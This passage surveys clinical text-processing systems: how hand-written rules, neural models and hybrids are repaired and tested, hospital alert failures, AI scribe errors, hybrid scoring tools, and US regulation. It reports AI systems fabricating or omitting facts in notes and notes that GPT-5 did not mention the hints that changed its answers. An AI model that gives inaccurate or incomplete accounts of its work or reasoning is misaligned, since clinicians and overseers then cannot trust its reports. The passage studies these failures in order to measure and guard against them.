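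A broader repair would accept any word that becomes "denies" when two neighbouring letters are swapped. This covers "deneis" and several other typos, but also the name "Denise". The program would then read "Denise has had chest pain since Monday" as a denial and record no chest pain. Rerunning the old tests would expose the problem only if they included a patient called Denise. If the test notes were anonymised, as research notes often are, the name would be missing and the new rule would pass. A developer could still find the problem by listing every word in the live archive that the new rule accepts.

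For the classifier, the developer first corrects the spelling and runs the sentence again. If the answer changes, the developer can use a short program that swaps letters to create training sentences with misspelt denials, and then retrain the model. Retraining makes the old tests more important, because the developer can't predict which other answers will change.

Suppose the classifier got 960 of 1,000 old sentences right before retraining and 965 afterwards. The change in accuracy is

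(errors fixed − errors introduced) / number of sentences

If a retrained model gets five more sentences right, it could have fixed five errors and introduced none, or fixed 20 and introduced 15. To find out, the developer has to compare the old and new answers one by one. Some answers might have changed even without the new examples, because training usually involves random choices. Retraining several times on the old data alone would show how much the answers vary by chance.

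An LLM might need only an extra sentence in its prompt, and a strong LLM from late 2026 would probably understand "deneis" without it. But the extra sentence would apply to every note, so the developer would have to rerun the old tests too. The developer should run each note more than once with both the old and new prompts, since some LLMs answer the same question differently from run to run.

If a repair introduces no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 sentences, that is 0.3%, or 300 errors in 100,000 sentences. The developer who added only "deneis" doesn't need this estimate, because they can read every affected sentence. This advantage of symbolic systems shrinks as repairs become broader. Developers of neural models can get some of the same benefit by running the old and new versions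 on the whole archive and reading only the notes on which they disagree. This is cheap with a small classifier but could be expensive with a commercial LLM.

### Models that change without a repair

A hospital that uses an LLM over the internet may get different answers without having changed anything. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that "GPT-4" referred to several versions that behaved differently. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June 2023. Zhang also mentions shifts on medical exam questions.

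*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* reports similar changes in chatbots' answers to 12 scenarios about thyroid nodules and thyroid cancer. Between April 2024 and March 2025, Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to the guidelines and others further from them. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of these changes.

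Hospitals can reduce the problem by using a fixed, dated version of a model, or by running an open model on their own computers. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends freezing the version and testing again before any upgrade. In that study, newer models generally scored higher, but scores varied so much among models released in the same period that a hospital couldn't choose a model by release date alone.

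*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* distinguishes a supplier's updates from local changes, such as a new report format or a different mix of patients, which can invalidate old test results even if the model stays the same. Local changes can also stop hand-written rules from working.

### Alerts that stopped working

The best-documented hand-written rules in daily use are those that trigger alerts in electronic health records. These rules mostly use coded fields, such as a drug list, rather than prose, so they are only indirect evidence about symbolic language systems. However, a program that converts notes into codes depends on the same kind of lists.

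*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved an alert for patients taking amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

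In November 2009, the hospital's record system changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code, but they wouldn't have triggered an alert in their first year anyway. The number of alerts declined slowly as old patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. Nobody noticed until February 2013, when the alert failed to appear as one of the researchers tried to show it to visitors.

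The hospital repaired the rule the next day, which fits the view that explicit rules are easy to fix. But the fault had lasted more than three years, and in that time the alert fired an estimated 9,774 fewer times than it should have. The number of patients affected was probably smaller, since one patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly. The researchers don't report whether any of them came to harm.

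After this discovery, the team plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. An alert reminding doctors to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped firing in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying any values, so the rule's conditions could never be met. Over 850 days, the system failed to issue about 177,000 of these reminders, again counting repeat reminders for the same child.

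The faulty rule was easy to read, but its history was hard to reconstruct. The log that staff kept by hand showed no change since 2006, and the automatic log was also faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes. They suspect that an engineer opened the wrong rule. If so, the tests would have covered only the rule the engineer meant to change, and the hospital had no regression testing for the others.

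People noticed false alarms much sooner. A software upgrade caused more than 850,000 unnecessary alerts, including suggestions that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram and a Pap smear. Users complained immediately, and the hospital fixed the problem within days. Another fault caused the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients who already took them. Users also reported this quickly, but the teams involved needed several weeks to trace it to an outside drug classification service that had failed after a server restart. The alert's own rule was correct, so reading it would not have revealed the fault.

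Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later collected 68 cases from 14 American sites. Users reported 37 of them, reviews of how often alerts fired revealed 17, and testing found only 5. The figure for testing is low partly because the researchers left out most faults that hospitals had caught before an alert went live. In 37 of the 68 cases, the rule had been wrong since its first day of use.

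The most common causes were mistakes in building or designing a rule, new codes that nobody had added to it, and defects in the record software. In one case, several rules shared a list of codes for coronary artery disease. An engineer corrected the list to repair one rule and broke another.

Other faults came from rules that suit most patients but fail on a particular combination. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes a system that warned about duplicate drugs only if the patient took both by the same route. This avoided pointless warnings when, for example, a patient used an antifungal shampoo and took the same drug as tablets. But it also suppressed the warning for patients taking one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection, which is potentially dangerous.

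A rule can also become a nuisance without containing an error. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic. One, which checked whether infected patients were in the right kind of isolation, began firing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no recent change to it. The increase came at about the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the researchers think this was one of several causes.

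Hospitals know how to prevent many of these failures. Circle Informatics' *best practices for preventing cds malfunctions* (2018) reports that a panel of experts agreed on 47 good practices but recognized that not every hospital has the staff and money to follow all of them.

### Errors in transcripts and AI scribes

Neural models now also write some of the notes. An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to approve. *For the record*, a 2026 review, separates the two steps because they can fail differently. A transcript should match what people said, while a note requires judgment about what to include.

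A system that processes a transcript can treat a transcription error as solid evidence. In the Chinese heart trial, speech recognition software transcribed a word as the similar-sounding word for "dead", and the LLM reported that the patient had died, although the rest of the conversation showed otherwise. Shi and colleagues' calls included 22 real deaths, and the figures imply that their best model reported 24. A rule that searched for "dead" would have made the same mistake, and its trace would have correctly shown that the word was in the transcript.

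A scribe with a camera still makes such errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested one on simulated interviews about patients' medication. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, or 2%. Nine errors were wrong dates of birth, which a hospital could catch by checking its records. In more dangerous errors, the scribe recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergies and replaced one drug in a combination tablet with another.

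The largest count of drafting errors seems to come from Asgari and colleagues. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinicians in their study checked 12,999 sentences from LLM-generated notes across 18 experimental set-ups. They judged that 1.47% of the sentences contained something with no basis in the original and put the omission rate at 3.45%. They considered 44% of the fabrications serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

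If fabrications occurred independently, a note of 20 sentences would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%

of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the real share of affected notes would be lower. The 1.47% is also an average over set-ups that a hospital might never use. Published rates for fabrications generally fall between 1% and 3%, according to *Beyond human ears*, but researchers define them differently. Some count only false statements, while others include omissions and inconsistencies.

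Omissions appear in nearly every evaluation. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care in 2025. None was consistently free of errors, and all six omitted information. Clinicians may find omissions harder to catch than fabrications, because a fabrication appears in the text, while noticing an omission requires remembering the conversation. With the alerts, staff similarly complained about false alarms but overlooked missing ones.

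Most checks of scribes in real clinics depend on the clinicians who use them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month American pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors and possible harm. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 study, clinicians audited their own notes and considered the scribe safe as long as someone read each note before filing it. They had been in the room, so they were well placed to spot errors, but a busy clinician who overlooked an omission when approving a note could easily overlook it again in an audit.

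Notes written by people also have gaps. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that clinicians commonly omit data when they present intensive care patients. A hospital therefore needs to compare a scribe's errors with those in its current notes rather than with a perfect record.

Scribe errors also affect every system that later reads the note. If a scribe writes "no known allergies" for the patient who is allergic to prawns, a symbolic program and an LLM will both extract that statement correctly. The symbolic program's trace will lead back to the sentence in the note, but not to the conversation that the scribe recorded wrongly. Only a recording of that conversation, or someone who remembers it, could reveal the mistake.

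### Errors that nobody counted

The 68 alert failures don't yield an error rate, because nobody knows how many alerts the 14 sites had or how long each had run. Hospitals also volunteered most of the cases. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, at least 3 of the 201 active alerts had faults that didn't affect the whole system. Others may have gone unnoticed, because a rule that has been wrong since its first day produces no sudden drop on a graph, and a rule that fails for one rare combination of drugs may hardly affect the total.

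Surveys also miss faults that respondents don't know about. Of the 29 hospital information officers who answered the first survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. In the later collection, 33 alerts fired wrongly and 18 failed to fire. Failures to fire could still be more common, since users are less likely to report them.

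Researchers can estimate the number of unseen faults if they search the same system in two independent ways. If the first search finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose users report 40 faults, a review of alert logs finds 20, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 faults (40 × 20 / 8), of which the hospital knows about 52. If both searches tend to miss the same faults, the true number is higher.

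The records also can't show whether symbolic systems or neural models are safer in use. Wright and colleagues counted missing alerts, while the scribe studies counted wrong sentences. The alerts acted on coded data, often for years, whereas the scribes drafted text that a clinician was supposed to check the same day. Some failures are also easier to investigate than others, since the Brigham team could read its system's source code, but a hospital that buys a scribe usually can't inspect its model.

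A fairer test would give a symbolic system and a neural model the same notes and the same task, then introduce problems such as a new drug code, an unfamiliar abbreviation or a changed report template. Researchers could measure how long the team maintaining each system took to notice each problem and repair it, and how many earlier answers the repair changed. Because the researchers would know which problems they had introduced, they could also count the ones that neither team found.

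## Trials of systems in which a model reads and rules decide

LLMs can read misspelled text such as "quit smokng", and ordinary code does arithmetic reliably, so many researchers now combine the two. Some of the systems in earlier sections did this loosely, for example by passing an LLM only the fields that rules couldn't read, or by giving it code books to consult. Other hybrids divide the work more strictly. In some, an LLM extracts facts from a note and code applies the guideline to them. In others, a neural model draws the conclusion and rules check it. An LLM can also write the rules, which people then correct before the program runs on its own.

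### Present, absent or unknown

A program that applies a guideline has to know which facts a note leaves out, and LLMs often judge this badly. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight LLMs short cases and asked whether each patient met the threshold of a standard clinical score. One of these scores, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke counts for 2 points, four other risk factors count for 1 each, and a total of 2 or more means high risk. If a case mentions a previous stroke, the patient is at high risk whatever the missing facts are. But if high blood pressure is the only known risk factor and the case doesn't mention diabetes, the total could be 1 or 2, so it's impossible to tell whether the patient meets the threshold.

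Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts allow, and T the threshold. The answer is certain only if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

With complete information, the models were nearly always right. When the missing facts could change the answer, GPT-5.2 recognized this in only 11% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 57%. A prompt that asked for written reasoning and encouraged the models to admit uncertainty raised these figures to 57% and 77%. However, models that withheld more answers when missing facts could change the result also tended to withhold more when the facts were sufficient. The researchers tested each model only on scores it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the scores didn't cause the errors. Of the 125 wrong answers with written reasoning, 102 came from the model assuming a plausible value for a missing fact.

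In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) took this judgment away from the LLM. The LLM labels each fact that a score needs as present, absent or unknown, and copies the words in the note that support the label. If the quotation isn't in the note, the code marks the fact as unknown. The code then converts units, works out every total that the unknown facts allow, and prompts the clinician only for facts that could change the patient's risk category.

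For example, the HEART score for chest pain gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 means moderate risk, and 7 or more means high risk. Suppose a note lacks only the troponin result, and the other four items add up to 2 points. The total could be 2, 3 or 4, which spans low and moderate risk, so the system prompts for the troponin result. If the other items added up to 0, the total could be at most 2, which is still low risk, so the system wouldn't prompt for it.

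A program that treated the missing troponin as normal would give the first patient 2 points and classify the risk as low. If the troponin was actually very high, the patient would belong in the moderate group.

### Results on 1,200 emergency cases

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested the system on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each of six scores. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, leaving out between a quarter and a third of the facts and including misleading details such as test results from an earlier visit. Half the notes were designed to leave the category undetermined. A simulated clinician answered the system's questions. In a noisy version of the test, the clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions and answered another 5% wrongly.

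In the hybrid, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did the reading. The hybrid's main competitor was an agent built on the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Like the hybrid, the agent could question the clinician and run the score calculator, but it decided for itself when it had enough information.

| | Hybrid | LLM agent | Ask about every missing fact | Treat missing facts as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
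| Accuracy, ideal clinician | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Questions per case, ideal clinician | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| Risk category too low, ideal clinician | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Accuracy, noisy clinician | 87.0% | 83.5% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Answered too early, noisy clinician | 0% | 2.7% | 0% | 38.7% |
| Risk category too low, noisy clinician | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 8.4% |

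The clearest result is that treating missing facts as normal is dangerous. The version that did this under-triaged about one patient in twelve, putting them in too low a risk category. It used the same LLM and calculators as the hybrid. Its errors came from a hand-written default, much like the Mayo program's non-smoker label.

This version nevertheless had the highest accuracy in the table when the clinician was noisy. The scoring counted an abstention as an error, and a system that asks few questions rarely asks one that the clinician can't answer. When this version did answer, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 97% for the hybrid.

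The hybrid's advantage over the agent is much smaller. The two were about equally accurate with an ideal clinician, although 9.5% of the agent's questions could not have changed the category. The hybrid did better with the noisy clinician, where the agent sometimes answered before it had enough information. On 559 messier notes, with typing errors and copied text, the agent did better (99.8% versus 98.6%) because Haiku made more mistakes reading them.

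The hybrid scored 99.5% on the messy notes with Qwen3.5-9B, a model that runs on a laptop. On the clean notes, Qwen missed 17% of the documented denials but marked them as unknown rather than present, so the system asked some needless questions instead of making wrong assumptions.

Accuracy would probably be lower on real notes, which are less tidy and less complete. Claude models may also be more accurate on notes written by another Claude model. In a small comparison, that advantage was about 3 points.

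Vera Zúñiga also ran the reading step on 584 published case reports. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Treating missing facts as normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports. These figures are approximate because some of the reference answers contain errors, but they suggest that a system that does not fill in missing facts with assumptions would often need more information from a clinician.

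### Rules that follow a treatment guideline

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested a similar division of labour on 1,000 lung cancer cases. Their system, MedDEx, uses an LLM to extract facts about the tumour. Code then works out the cancer's stage and selects one of nine treatment scenarios from the guidelines, and the LLM writes a plan for that scenario.

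In one experiment, the rules and an LLM received the same patient facts and the correct stage. The rules selected the scenario that matched the clinicians' plan in 79.9% of cases. The LLM matched it in 38.3% when it had only a list of the scenarios, and in 59.5% when it also had the guideline's entry rules word for word. Asking for written reasoning didn't help, and adding nine worked examples lowered the figure to 35.4%.

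This gap may not exist for stronger models. Lu and colleagues tested only LLMs with 7 or 8 billion weights, released in 2024 and 2025. They used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to draft the code for the rules, but didn't test whether either could apply the guideline directly. A model that can turn a guideline into working code can probably apply it fairly well.

Another of their experiments shows how much the rules depend on the model's reading. With the full system, the rules matched the clinicians' scenario in 67.0% of cases. When the same rules received a free-text description of the patient and a stage guessed by the LLM, they matched it in only 24.7%. The full system got the exact stage right in just 27% of these cases, but it could still select the right scenario more often, presumably because neighbouring stages often lead to the same treatment.

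Code does less in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026), where a neural model finds each instruction and the phrase that gives its timing, and code calculates the date. On synthetic notes, this system achieved an F1 of 0.986 for pairing actions with dates, even for types of action missing from its training data. A version of LLaMA-3 trained on the same notes scored 0.510 on types it had seen in training. The researchers acknowledge that an LLM with access to a calculator would close most of this gap. A hospital can therefore get reliable arithmetic without using rules to make the whole decision, as Vera Zúñiga's agent also showed.

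### Checking a diagnosis with logic

Rules can also check a conclusion that a neural model has already drawn. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check to reports that a model drafts from chest X-rays. In each report, the findings describe the image and the impression gives the diagnoses. The check tests whether each diagnosis follows from the findings.

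An LLM first turns the findings into a list of yes-or-no facts, F. The system also has a set of medical rules, K, which GPT-5.2 drafted and clinicians corrected. For each diagnosis d, a logic program called Z3 looks for a way to make this statement true:

F ∧ K ∧ ¬d

The statement means that the findings and the rules hold but the diagnosis is false. If that is impossible, the diagnosis follows from the findings, and the system keeps it in the report. Otherwise, the findings don't establish the diagnosis, and the system deletes it. Suppose that, under one rule, a "blunted costophrenic angle" (a rounded-off corner at the base of the lung) means fluid around the lung. The system would then keep a diagnosis of fluid in a report that mentions the blunted angle, but delete it from a report that describes only an enlarged heart.

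Singh and colleagues tested this on seven models and two collections of labelled X-rays. Precision rose and recall fell in every case, but by amounts that varied greatly. On one collection, MedGemma-27B gained 17.8 points of precision and lost 3.3 points of recall. On the other, Lingshu-7B gained 0.3 points of precision and lost 9.2 points of recall, so the check removed many correct diagnoses while barely improving precision. Singh and colleagues describe the loss of recall as small and clinically worthwhile, which seems reasonable for the MedGemma-27B result but not for the Lingshu-7B one.

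The check assumes that any finding the report doesn't mention is absent. Singh and colleagues justify this by normal reporting practice, which treats unmentioned significant findings the same way. The assumption is safer for an X-ray report than for an emergency note, because a radiologist has seen the whole image, while an emergency note may not mention troponin because nobody measured it. But in this experiment a neural model wrote the reports, so if it missed a finding, the check would record that finding as absent.

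A system's programming language can also introduce the same assumption. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an LLM to turn notes into facts for Prolog, a logic programming language, and lets clinicians edit the diagnostic rules. On artificial patient descriptions, the system ranked the right diagnosis first in 44.8% of cases, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

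One of their example rules diagnoses stable angina, chest pain from narrowed heart arteries, if the pain comes on with exertion, the patient has a risk factor, and troponin is not elevated. Prolog treats any statement it can't prove as false, so the rule would also fire if nobody had tested the troponin. The patient in their example had a normal result, so the problem doesn't show. A clinician reading the rule could easily miss it, since "not elevated" sounds like a test result.

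### Restricting what the model may record as fact

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lets an LLM record only basic facts from the source, never a conclusion that a rule is supposed to reach. In a lung screening program, for example, the model could record packs per day and years of smoking, but not "eligible for screening". This prevents the model from deciding the answer itself and passing it to the rules as a fact.

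In one system for medical calculations, an LLM reads each case twice, and code calculates an answer only if both readings produce the same values. On 1,100 questions covering 55 calculators, the system using a DeepSeek model answered 66.6% of the questions, and 95.2% of those answers were correct. When the same model answered every question directly, with reference material available, 85.5% of its answers were correct.

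Li and colleagues then had the model answer the withheld questions directly, without the check, which raised the share of all questions answered correctly to 90.4%. The figures imply that about 80% of these unchecked answers were right, so disagreement between readings identified the harder questions. A hospital could use both kinds of answer, but staff would need to see which had passed the check.

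Reading a note twice doesn't help if the model misreads it the same way both times. Suppose the model makes the same mistake on every reading for a share β of the questions. On the others, it makes only random slips, and each reading is right with a probability of at least ½ + δ. If the system reads each case k times and answers only when a majority agree, its rate of wrong answers is at most

β + e^(−2kδ²)

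If β is 3% and each of the other readings is right 90% of the time, δ is 0.4. With 20 readings, the second term falls below 0.2%, but the 3% remains no matter how many times the model reads the case.

Such errors were hard to remove in an experiment on legal contracts. The DeepSeek model's two readings agreed on 252 wrong answers. An LLM then rechecked the supporting facts against the contract. This caught 63 of the wrong answers, while the other 189 passed every check, and it also withheld 51 correct answers.

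### Correct reasoning from a misread note

Rules that make or check a decision rely on what a neural model has read, so if the model misreads a note, the conclusion can be wrong even when the rules are applied correctly. Suppose an emergency note documents 2 HEART points and mentions a normal troponin result from last month. If the LLM records it as today's result, the code detects no missing fact, calculates a total of 2 and reports low risk without requesting more information. The quotation check passes because the words are in the note. Every step after the misreading is correct, so the trace would look convincing.

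The quotation check catches invented text but not misunderstood text, so it would also pass if an LLM took the abbreviation "MS" for the wrong disease. In Vera Zúñiga's test on real case reports, the true answer fell outside the code's range of possible answers in 7% of reports with Haiku and 5% with Qwen. This happened because the models misread facts, mostly those for the HEART score.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their guarantee holds only if the findings describe the image correctly and the LLM translates them correctly into logic. Experts found no errors in the 100 translations they checked, which is encouraging but consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. The logic cannot detect when the model has misread the image.

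Small reading errors also add up. If a rule needs five facts and the LLM gets each right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Fewer than 10% of decisions will usually be wrong, because many misreadings don't change the patient's category.

One remedy is to ask a clinician to confirm facts that the LLM is unsure of. Vera Zúñiga's system did this when a fact could affect the decision and the LLM's confidence in it was below 90%. Across the 1,200 cases, this took about 18 confirmations and caught 9 errors. Raising the threshold to 99% caught 19 errors but took nearly 1,000 confirmations, so finding the errors the LLM was more confident about required far more checks per error.

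Another remedy is to compare the system's output with its source. Sigloch and Benzmüller do this for reports on damaged medical devices in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026). Their system compares dates and serial numbers exactly, allowing for different date formats, and uses a neural model to check whether free text resembles anything in the source. It detected over 83% of the invented dates and serial numbers and 72% of the invented free text. Similarity is a weak test for clinical notes, though, since "no chest pain" and "chest pain" are very similar as text.

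### Rules written by a language model

An LLM can also write rules before any patient's note arrives. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) has an LLM write text patterns from labelled examples. The program tests the patterns on separate examples, shows the LLM their mistakes, and accepts a revision only if F1 on those examples doesn't fall or precision improves. People can read the patterns and comment on them. The finished patterns run without the LLM, so the same text always gets the same result, and each passage takes less than a thousandth of a second.

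Kovács and colleagues tested this on court decisions rather than clinical notes. The task was to find personal information, which hospitals also have to remove from notes before sharing them for research. Patterns that the LLM, Kimi-K2.6, wrote in a single attempt had an F1 of 74 on dates, quantities and case numbers, but only 7 on names, organizations, places and similar types. Repeatedly testing and revising the patterns raised these scores to about 84 and 44. Prompting the LLM directly still worked better on the second group, with an F1 of 57.

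One pattern for quantities also matched case numbers such as "1432/03". A person wrote a one-sentence correction, the LLM revised the pattern, and the F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The whole round of repairs covered three patterns and took 92 seconds. But the score for personal attributes such as nationality, which nobody had asked to change, fell from 40.4 to 37.7, so even readable rules need regression testing when an LLM edits them.

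*Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* (Yan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on writing rules from medical definitions that researchers use to find patients with a given disease in hospital databases, mostly through codes and test results. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, turned the definitions of five conditions into 30 database queries, which two experts reviewed.

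All 30 queries ran after minor fixes, but many were wrong. For autoimmune disease, o3 accepted a single diagnosis or test result where the definition required repeated diagnoses over time. Claude included made-up autoimmune conditions and left out real ones. Its query for kidney injury used "at least 3 times" the patient's normal creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, where the definition said "more than 3 times". An expert could easily overlook this error, which would misclassify every patient whose level was exactly 3 times normal.

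Reviewing a query has a large advantage over checking an LLM's answers, because a single correction applies to every patient. An LLM that reads each note separately can make a new mistake each time. Yan and colleagues concluded that experts must still review every query. They didn't check the resulting patient lists against the patients' records, so the practical effect of the errors is unknown.

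Both models did best on autoimmune disease, despite the errors above, because its definition set out the logic in explicit steps. They did worst when they received only a diagram. An LLM can save people much of the coding work, but someone still has to state the medical knowledge precisely.

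## How reliability and explanation requirements shape the choice of system

A hospital choosing between rules, a neural model and a hybrid has to decide whether to insist on a system whose workings people can follow or accept any system that does well enough in tests. Researchers were arguing about this before hospitals began using LLMs, and regulators have since adopted parts of both positions.

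### Interpretable by design or tested for accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for building models that people can understand instead of adding explanations to black boxes. Such an explanation is in effect a second, simpler model of the black box. People could use the simpler model instead if the two always matched. Otherwise, the explanation will sometimes give a false account of a decision, and the user won't know when.

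*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that the field developed on low-stakes tasks such as recognizing handwriting and placing advertisements. In a high-stakes decision, even one error could be too many. The paper questions whether such decisions ever require a black box, and criticizes most developers for never trying to build an interpretable alternative.

This is not quite an argument for symbolic systems, because many of the models Rudin recommends learn from data. One example is a short point score that a computer fits to patient records. These models also work best when the inputs are already meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. Extracting those facts is most of the task with clinical notes, and a point score can't extract them from text such as "smoked 3 packs per day x 17 years".

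By contrast, the philosopher Alex London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), would put tested accuracy ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. In his account, justifying a recommendation requires a model of the causes at work and principles for acting on them. Medicine often lacks this knowledge or has it wrong, and treatments with a convincing rationale have failed in trials.

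The comparison with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked, suits systems that predict outcomes better than systems that read clinical notes. Nobody fully understands why one tumour spreads and another doesn't, but any competent reader can explain how a note shows that a patient used to smoke. Drug trials also measure average effects, which can hide failures in rare cases.

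In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) distrust explanations added afterwards, as Rudin does, but their conclusion is closer to London's. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to increase trust or transparency, or reduce bias, in decisions about individual patients. They prefer rigorous testing, including at other hospitals, and warn against making explanations compulsory. The later finding that GPT-5 never mentioned the wrong hints that had changed its answers supports their caution. But Ghassemi has recommended explanations for auditing systems and catching their flaws, in a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

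In their reply, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept some of these criticisms but argue that validation alone can't keep people in control of a system. A test covers only the conditions when it is run. The amiodarone alert in Boston, for example, presumably worked until the drug's code changed. The alert's readable rule made the repair quick but didn't help anyone notice the fault, so a hospital also needs monitoring.

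The dispute is easier to settle if reading a note and deciding what to do about it are separate steps. Systems can meet Rudin's demand with little loss when deciding what to do, because many guidelines are already written as explicit criteria. Meeting it when reading notes can greatly reduce accuracy. In the Japanese study, for instance, the physicians' rules were far worse than LLMs at identifying when symptoms began.

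### The American test of independent review

In the United States, much depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but developers have good reason to follow it. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four criteria:

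1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as discharge summaries, radiologists' reports and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last criterion is the closest American law comes to requiring an explanation. The agency recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and report the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing. According to the guidance, clinicians also benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, for example how the patient's data matched a guideline's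 criteria.

A symbolic system can supply that last item with little extra work, but the guidance doesn't require a symbolic system. It lists "AI/ML techniques" alongside expert panels and statistical modelling as approaches that a developer might summarise for users.

In its examples, a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure passes because it names the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient matches them and reports missing data. Another program, which learned from 100,000 cases at 10 sites to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram, fails because its developers didn't tell clinicians which facts it took from the record, whether they had tested it on separate data, or which variables influenced its suggestions. A third, which ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, fails because it doesn't give the full study reports or identify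 the ones that best match the patient.

Under the guidance, a program that fails the criteria is treated as a device rather than banned, and the agency can require evidence that it is safe and effective. An opaque model with strong test results can therefore still reach hospitals, which is roughly what London would want.

The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that software previously had to offer a list of options to qualify, but under the 2026 revision the agency will tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. Software for urgent decisions is still treated as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review anything. A sepsis alarm built from ten readable rules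 would therefore still be a device. Covington also notes that the agency has not defined "time critical".

### A disclosure rule that is about to end

American hospitals also rely on federal certification of their record software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool since January 2025, including who paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are. People call this list a "model card".

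The rule defined predictive tools as those that learn from training data, and it required developers to disclose less about tools built from hand-written rules. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the disclosures for hand-written rules included the source in the literature, the developer, the funding and the use of demographic data. The rule did not require vendors to choose a symbolic design.

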